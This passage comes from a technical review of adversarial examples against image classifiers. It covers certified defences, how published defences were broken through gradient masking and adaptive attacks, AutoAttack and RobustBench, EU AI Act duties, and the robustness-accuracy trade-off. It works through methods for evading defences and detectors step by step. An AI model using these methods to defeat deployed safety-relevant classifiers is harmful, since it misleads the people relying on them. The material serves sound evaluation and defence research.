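IBP's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but it is low. The adversarially trained network whose training Rice and colleagues stopped early scored 56.8% under PGD at the same budget, and most developers would prefer it even though nobody can prove how robust it is. BRONet-L's certified accuracy falls to 42.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, which is still below the 0.5 commonly used for CIFAR-10. Its ℓ2 proof is also little help against ℓ∞ attacks, and one at 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 21.0%.

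Smoothing has improved more, largely because of better ways to remove the noise. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues placed a denoising network in front of the classifier, which let them use a ready-made classifier that had never trained on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) removed the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, and beat all earlier certified defences on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii up to 2. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

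A single noise level still suits some images better than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify it. The proof holds up to the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise level and one for the label. At radii of 0.5 and 0.75, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% and 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. Each prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

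*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its method is also nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. But it calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each image instead of counting votes. Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no such approximation, so the 84.3% is a weaker guarantee than theirs.

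## How defences are tested, and why many failed (2017–2026)

Most defences come without a proof, so the main evidence that they work is that somebody attacked them and failed. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search stopped too early, used an unsuitable loss or followed a useless gradient. The measured robust accuracy looks the same either way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas its inventors would have to show that no attack can succeed.

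### Distillation and the detectors

Defensive distillation was an early defence that worked only against attacks that followed an uninformative gradient. Carlini and Wagner broke it by changing the attack's loss function.

Other defences left the classifier unchanged and added a detector to reject altered images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. A detector also computes its answer from the pixels, so an attacker can treat "rejected" as one more class and look for a change that avoids both it and the correct label. However, a step toward one of these goals can undo progress on the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reduced this problem by taking each step toward one goal at right angles to the other goal's gradient, and evaded four newer detectors.

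### A rounding step that hides the gradient

A defence masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist nearby but following the gradients does not lead to them. Rounding the pixel values before the classifier receives them is a simple way to cause this.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value x to the nearest multiple of 16 and calls the result g(x). A value of 129 becomes 128, and so do 130 and 131. The graph of g is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps, so its slope g′(x) is zero at almost every point. The chain rule then gives

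gradient for x = gradient for g(x) × g′(x) = gradient for g(x) × 0 = 0.

PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the loss gradient. When the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so the image stays at its starting point and the attack fails.

Adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can raise a value from 129, which rounds to 128, to 137, which rounds to 144. The classifier then receives a change of 16 steps. Suppose 100 pixels have the value 129, and each extra step of brightness in one pixel reaching the classifier lowers the lead of "stop" over "speed limit" by 0.002. The lead starts at 1.9. Raising all 100 pixels to 137 lowers it by 100 × 16 × 0.002 = 3.2, to −1.3, so the answer changes to "speed limit".

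To find this change, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the model's answer but treats g(x) as x when computing the gradient. The slope of that function is 1, so the gradient for g(x) passes through unchanged. With steps of 3, each pixel moves from 129 to 132, then 135, then 137, the budget's limit. The first two steps don't change the answer, because 132 and 135 still round to 128, but the third does.

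In this example, rounding helped the attacker, since the same change would have lowered the lead by only 1.6 without rounding. The attacker can raise a starting value of 129 just enough for it to round to the next level. A starting value of 121 also rounds to 128, but the attacker can raise it only to 129, which still rounds to 128. Averaged over all starting values, a change of 8 before rounding still produces a change of 8 afterwards, so the defence has hidden the gradient without making the model more robust.

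Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The smooth stand-in can be any function that resembles the awkward step, but it should replace that step only when calculating gradients. Using it to compute the model's output as well made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues used this and two other techniques on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that were said to withstand white-box attacks but came without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

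The seven defences obscured their gradients in different ways. Thermometer encoding replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became 1111110000. This has the same flat steps as rounding, so the attackers used a set of smooth ramps as a stand-in when computing the gradient. Other defences resized the image at random or switched off random parts of the network, which made each gradient partly random. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws, the method that had produced the 3D-printed turtle. PixelDefend first searched for a more natural-looking version of the image, a calculation so long that the gradient could shrink to nothing or grow out of control. A smooth stand-in worked here too.

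| Defence | Images | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the random-resizing defence called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over a sample of those choices defeated the defence.

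The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues, and could not disprove its inventors' claims. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse, at 30%. Its developers had trained the network against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it had never learned to resist a strong one.

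### Warning signs

Masked gradients often leave traces in a defence's own test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the attacker knows less.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
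- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.

The thermometer paper contained one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%. The five signs are grounds for suspicion, but a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of them.

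Athalye and colleagues also recommended adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence once its details are final. The following year, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences.

### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They also picked thirteen recent defences, each built on a different idea, from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most added no robustness, since their accuracy fell to that of an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline. The team chose the defences before knowing the results and reported all thirteen results, so they are stronger evidence than a collection of known failures would be.

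The defences' inventors had usually tested them with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered and attacked those. They also replaced loss functions that did not measure what the attacker wanted, because even a perfect search with a badly chosen loss can end on an image that the model still labels correctly.

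Several of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples by the unusual values they produce inside the network. An attacker can alter an image until its internal values match those of an ordinary photograph of another class, so that the detector does not flag it.

Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the k largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. By design, a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient gives no useful direction. An attack that tries changes and compares the resulting scores can do better against such models than one that follows gradients.

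Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. If every defence needs its own attack, the result of a test depends on the skill and effort of the evaluator, who is often the defence's inventor and has little reason to want the attack to succeed.

### AutoAttack's four components

A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a partial remedy, a set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its settings are fixed, so a defence's inventor cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that attacks should also be tailored to each defence.

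Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and a poor choice can leave it stuck well below the highest loss. The self-adjusting versions start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best image found so far.

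The first version uses the standard loss, which a defence can disable by making all its scores larger, as distillation did.

The second version therefore uses a loss based on ratios of scores:

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the toy model, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the loss is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive when another class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine likely wrong classes, one at a time.

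The third attack, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the scores and works on some models whose loss gradient is masked. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is included mainly to test defences that defeat the other three.

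Three of AutoAttack's four attacks fail badly on some models. One network's accuracy was 89.48% under PGD with the standard loss and 0.00% under PGD with the ratio loss. The fourth attack, PGD with the ratio loss, was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model. Attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images, so AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four finds an adversarial example.

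Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The adversarially trained networks lost much less, so most of their reported robustness was real. The PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.42%.

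### How RobustBench admits a model

RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack results. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, accept a new entry if a public paper describes the method and the developers share the trained weights, so that the organisers can repeat the test. Developers who don't share their weights can run AutoAttack themselves, but the organisers mark the result "unverified" and may later remove it.

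The rules also exclude three kinds of model on which a fixed test is unreliable:

- models whose gradient is zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- randomised models, which may give the same image different labels on different runs;
- models that adapt each input by running a search before classifying it, since a gradient through that search is hard or very expensive to compute.

These are close to the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues found. Excluding such models keeps the ranking trustworthy, but it also leaves out any that might be robust for good reasons. Randomized smoothing, for instance, is backed by a proof but breaks the second rule.

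Croce and Hein tested randomised defences with a modified AutoAttack that averaged over 20 draws. They left out FAB, one of its usual attacks, because it stops at the boundary between classes, where a little noise can restore the correct answer. The modified test found lower accuracy under attack than the defences' inventors had reported in all nine cases, and the difference was more than 10 points in seven of them.

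A model can satisfy the rules and still get a misleadingly high robust accuracy in the test. k-Winners-Take-All had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Unusually, Square Attack had lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which outsiders can update with results from their own adaptive attacks.

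### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan repeated much of this history. It shrank each image to several resolutions, added noise, and fed all the copies to one network. Classifiers attached to the network's inner layers each scored the classes. A rule called CrossMax then adjusted the scores so that no single layer or class could dominate, and took a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that, without adversarial training, the defence reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

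They had tested it with AutoAttack, and their second argument was based on the model's gradients. When they used these gradients to turn a blank image into a "cat", the result had cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks behave the same way, which suggested that the gradients were informative and that the model relied on features people would recognise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They first plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. To test the original attack, they then retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one for every image, but this attack did so for only 60% of them.

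Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that simpler model, and transferred them to the full defence.

| Attack, within 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, transferred from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
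| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures come from only 100 images per collection and vary by two or three points between runs, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large for that to matter. The tests used models produced by the inventors' public code because the larger models behind their best results were not available. The model did have cat-like gradients, but it was still easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net, an earlier defence and one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke, had combined the same two properties.

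Zhang and colleagues, who attacked Fort's defence, also made a mistake that led an early version of their report to overstate the damage. Their code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the allowed limit. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

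### Is the problem getting harder?

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues argue that even the problem of small pixel changes remains "largely unsolved" after a decade of research, although it has a clear definition, a fixed limit on the attacker's changes and an obvious measure of success. Researchers have since turned to large language models, for which none of these exists. An attacker may type anything, and evaluators must decide whether an answer is harmful, often by using another language model. That model can be wrong, and an attacker can fool it too. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers can't be sure of reproducing a result.

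Vision-language models share some of these difficulties. They answer in free text, so the test of the attack on GPT-5 and Gemini also used another language model to judge the answers. But Rando and colleagues also blame the failure of automated attacks on the fact that an attacker can change text only word by word. Pixels vary almost continuously, so gradients remain useful for altering images. Evaluators can therefore search for attacks on these models much as before, but have more trouble agreeing on what counts as success.

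For image classifiers, the record is less bleak than their summary suggests. Evaluators now have methods that reliably expose weak defences, and adversarial training has held up against them. But people who invent defences do not try hard enough to break their own work with these methods.

### Measuring the smallest successful change

RobustBench ranks models at a single budget, and a different budget can produce a different order. Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on four images are 9, 9, 9 and 10 brightness steps, and for model B they are 4, 7, 15 and 20. At a budget of 8 steps, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At a budget of 12, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

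In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by using minimum-norm attacks. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, these search for the smallest change that causes an error. Once an evaluator has the size of that change for every image, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of correctly classified images that need a change larger than ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve.

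Scionis and colleagues start with a pool of seven attack methods, with various restarts and target classes. A greedy procedure combines attacks from this pool, repeatedly giving more queries to whichever one improves the result most per query. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, using AutoAttack's components, but Scionis and colleagues also let the evaluator stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

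They built their combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. They compared each attack with a benchmark curve made from the smallest change that any attack in the pool had found for each image. With 12,000 queries, the new combinations came at least as close to that curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 models under the ℓ1 norm, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

Under ℓ∞ the gains were tiny, because AutoAttack already scored above 98% of the benchmark on all 13. The comparison also somewhat favours the new attacks, since their own pool defines the benchmark and AutoAttack's curve was pieced together from ten budgets. The pool's methods all use gradients, and it has no counterpart to Square Attack, so a defence that masks gradients might look stronger under the new test than under AutoAttack.

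The evidence against ranking at one budget is more convincing. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve, as a share of the area for a hypothetical model that matches whichever real model does best on each image. This gives a single ranking without choosing a budget, but it includes budgets that may not matter for a particular product, and the scores change when a better model is added to the comparison.

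### What official texts require

NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues), is voluntary guidance and sets no minimum robust accuracy for products. According to the taxonomy, adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification are the families of defence against evasion that have proved resilient, though each has drawbacks.

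Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify how strong an attack a system must withstand, which test to use or what result counts as a pass. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

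These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, must mainly follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. The instructions must state the level of robustness the provider tested. If the provider tested with a weak attack, the stated level will be too high, and the deployer will usually be unable to check it.

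The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as identifying people by their faces in a crowd, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through a separate vehicle approval system.

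## Whether robustness must cost accuracy (2018–2022)

Adversarial training has withstood careful attacks better than most other defences, but it makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues lost about eight percentage points. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers disagreed about the reason. Some argued that the loss follows from the images themselves and is unavoidable for any robust classifier. Others blamed small training sets, imperfect training methods or the field's definition of a robust error, all of which can change. If the loss were unavoidable, anyone deploying a classifier would have to choose between more everyday mistakes and more vulnerability to attack.

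### A cost that grows with the budget

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each against an attacker with a different ℓ∞ budget, and tested each network against an attacker with the budget used in its training.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with standard training |
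|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The trade-off remained when training included unaltered images. With half of each batch unaltered, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

On some tasks, adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy. On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 gave 99.36% clean accuracy, compared with 99.31% for standard training. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a small part of the MNIST training set, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, apparently because the altered digits served as extra examples. As they added images, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

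### Data for which no classifier avoids the cost

To explain this, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which the cost is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier has to infer the label from the input's features, which are simply numbers:

- one strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features each come from a bell curve with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

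With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03·y, but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06·y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and their average gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

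Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%.

This number comes from a simple count. Among 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is right for 9,500 and wrong for the other 500, where it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 mistakes. It is most robust when all 100 are on the conflicting inputs, so that it follows the strong feature in 100 of those 500, or 20%.

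The attacker then reverses the weak features of every input. The 9,500 inputs with a correct strong feature now look like conflicting ones, so the classifier follows the strong feature in 20% of them and gets 1,900 right. In the other 500, all the features now point to the wrong label, and the classifier gets every one wrong. Its accuracy on the 10,000 inputs is therefore 19%.

The limit on accuracy under attack rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the limit applies to every classifier, even one built with exact knowledge of the data distribution.

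The proof does not show that photographs resemble this problem. People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off, since they recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes hardly affect them. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. This answer holds only if real photographs contain such patterns.

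### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for these patterns. They call a feature f useful if it tends to agree with the label y, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. The feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature, like the weak features in the artificial problem, is useful only when nobody attacks it.

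Their best-known experiment trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to a person:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "deer".
3. Use PGD to change the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so that the network labels it "deer".
4. Save the altered image, which still looks like a cat, with the label "deer".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

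In one version, the researchers chose the new class at random. In the other, they replaced each label with the next one on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all deer were labeled "dog". They repeated both versions on part of ImageNet, with the classes grouped into nine broader ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
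| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for shifted labels is more striking because what a person could see in those training images didn't match the labels. A network that learned from the visible content would call a deer a dog. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the network gave the correct answer 43.7% of the time and the shifted one 16.2% of the time, so it had mostly learned from the faint changes.

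As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the same alterations using an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. The network trained on shifted labels gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible shapes.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They started from unrelated images and adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same internal values as it did for the original training images. Standard training on the new images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 95.25% and 4.49% for standard training on the original images. Changing only the training images therefore made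 a network much more robust, but still far less robust than the adversarially trained network, which scored 82.48% under the same attack.

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with shifted labels. The more a design learned from these images, the more often transferred adversarial examples fooled it, as one would expect if the networks had learned the same non-robust features.

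### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commentators successfully repeated the relabelling experiment, and nobody reported a failed attempt. The objections were about what the results meant.

Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that PGD can also push robust features slightly towards the new label. When the labels are random, a network could learn from these small changes, because nothing else connects the robust features to the labels. He estimated that this accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy. He found no evidence of the same effect with shifted labels, where robust features strongly indicate the wrong class.

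Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. He regards these examples as bugs, meaning faults of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. He also showed that adversarial examples can arise in data with no non-robust features, for instance when some training labels are wrong.

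Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* showed that a network can also learn from mislabelled images that nobody has altered, such as images that another network has misclassified. The relabelling experiment may then be one case of a more general effect, in which the first network's labels pass on what it has learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely agreed, but argued that the first network can only pass on something useful if it has learned patterns that work on real images. For example, if it associates green with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

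They also said that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing the faults of individual networks will not remove the problem. This claim is weaker than the title of the original paper suggests, but the result with shifted labels supports it well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the theory as widely accepted, but argues that evaluations should distinguish adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from those that do not.

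The existence of non-robust features does not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which standard training relies partly on a non-robust feature, even though a classifier that ignored it would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ignoring non-robust features lowers accuracy only if the robust ones are not accurate enough by themselves, like the strong feature that is right 95% of the time.

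### TRADES and its adjustable weight

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They start by splitting the robust error, the share of images that a network gets wrong under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

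The natural error is the share of images that the network already misclassifies when they are unaltered. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across a class boundary within the budget. The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255 divide as follows:

| Training images | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
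| Unaltered | 7.80% | 92.20% | 100.00% |
| Half unaltered, half altered | 15.28% | 47.16% | 62.44% |
| Altered | 20.43% | 37.64% | 58.07% |

The training loss in TRADES has one term for each kind of error. The software minimises the average, over all training images, of

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x′)), where the maximum runs over every x′ within ε of x.

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. A PGD search finds the altered image x′ that changes the network's output the most.

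Suppose the toy road-sign model gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 for "stop", "give way" and "speed limit", and an attack changes them to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The ordinary loss is 0.42 and the divergence is 0.66·ln(0.66/0.30) + 0.24·ln(0.24/0.60) ≈ 0.30. With β = 1, the total is 0.72, mostly from the ordinary loss. With β = 6, the total is 2.22, of which 1.80 comes from the divergence, so training concentrates on keeping the output steady under attack.

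With β = 0, TRADES is the same as standard training. At the other extreme, a network can make the second term zero by giving every image the same probabilities, but then it can't classify images, even though attacks can't change its output. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6%.

The equation for robust error holds for any classifier by definition, so it cannot show that reducing one kind of error must increase the other. The effect of β shows a trade-off only among the networks TRADES finds, and another method might find better ones.

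### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) argued that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets, including CIFAR-10, and found that even the closest pairs were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps, and any two images of different classes in a collection differ by at least 17 steps in some pixel. An altered photograph of a cat is then within 8 steps of the original and at least 9 steps from every image of another class. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the collection will therefore be right on every image, altered or not.

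This classifier needs the correct labels for the images it is tested on. Its existence proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those images, but it cannot be used on new ones. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on all possible images, but they argue that very similar images with different labels must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods, which either fail to keep the network's output steady when an image changes slightly or generalise poorly to new images.

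However, data from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two inputs with 10,000 random features almost always differ by more than 2 in at least one feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12. A nearest-example classifier would be perfect on any sample whose labels it already had, yet no classifier could exceed the 19% limit on new inputs while keeping 99% clean accuracy. The measurements rule out near-identical pictures with different labels as an obstacle, but robustness could still inherently reduce accuracy.

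### Too few examples

Making a model robust can also reduce its accuracy when a rule that is both accurate and robust exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) demonstrates this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. The paper assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data.

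Suppose the correct rule is y = x₁, so the correct weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. The two inputs vary independently around zero, with x₁² averaging 1 and x₂² averaging 10. The original training data contain no information about either weight, so the learner sets both to 0 and has an average squared error of 1.

If we now add one example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The average squared error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, even though the example fits the correct rule. The error rises because x₂, which varies more than x₁ in ordinary data, now has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0. Another correct example with a different ratio of x₁ to x₂ would fix the weights at 1 and 0 and remove the error. In adversarial training, the altered images correspond to the first added example.

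Raghunathan and colleagues studied a remedy called robust self-training. The developer first trains a standard model and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs. A second model must then fit the added examples while staying as close as possible to the standard model's answers on ordinary inputs. In the example, this gives weights of 10/11 and 1/11 and reduces the error to 0.09. The researchers proved that, for linear regression without noise, robust self-training improves robustness without increasing the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, where the proof does not apply, they reported that it improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training.

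The proof assumes that some rule is both accurate and robust, an assumption that fails in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. It therefore shows that robustness need not inherently reduce accuracy, but it does not show that a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy on photographs.

### What counts as an error

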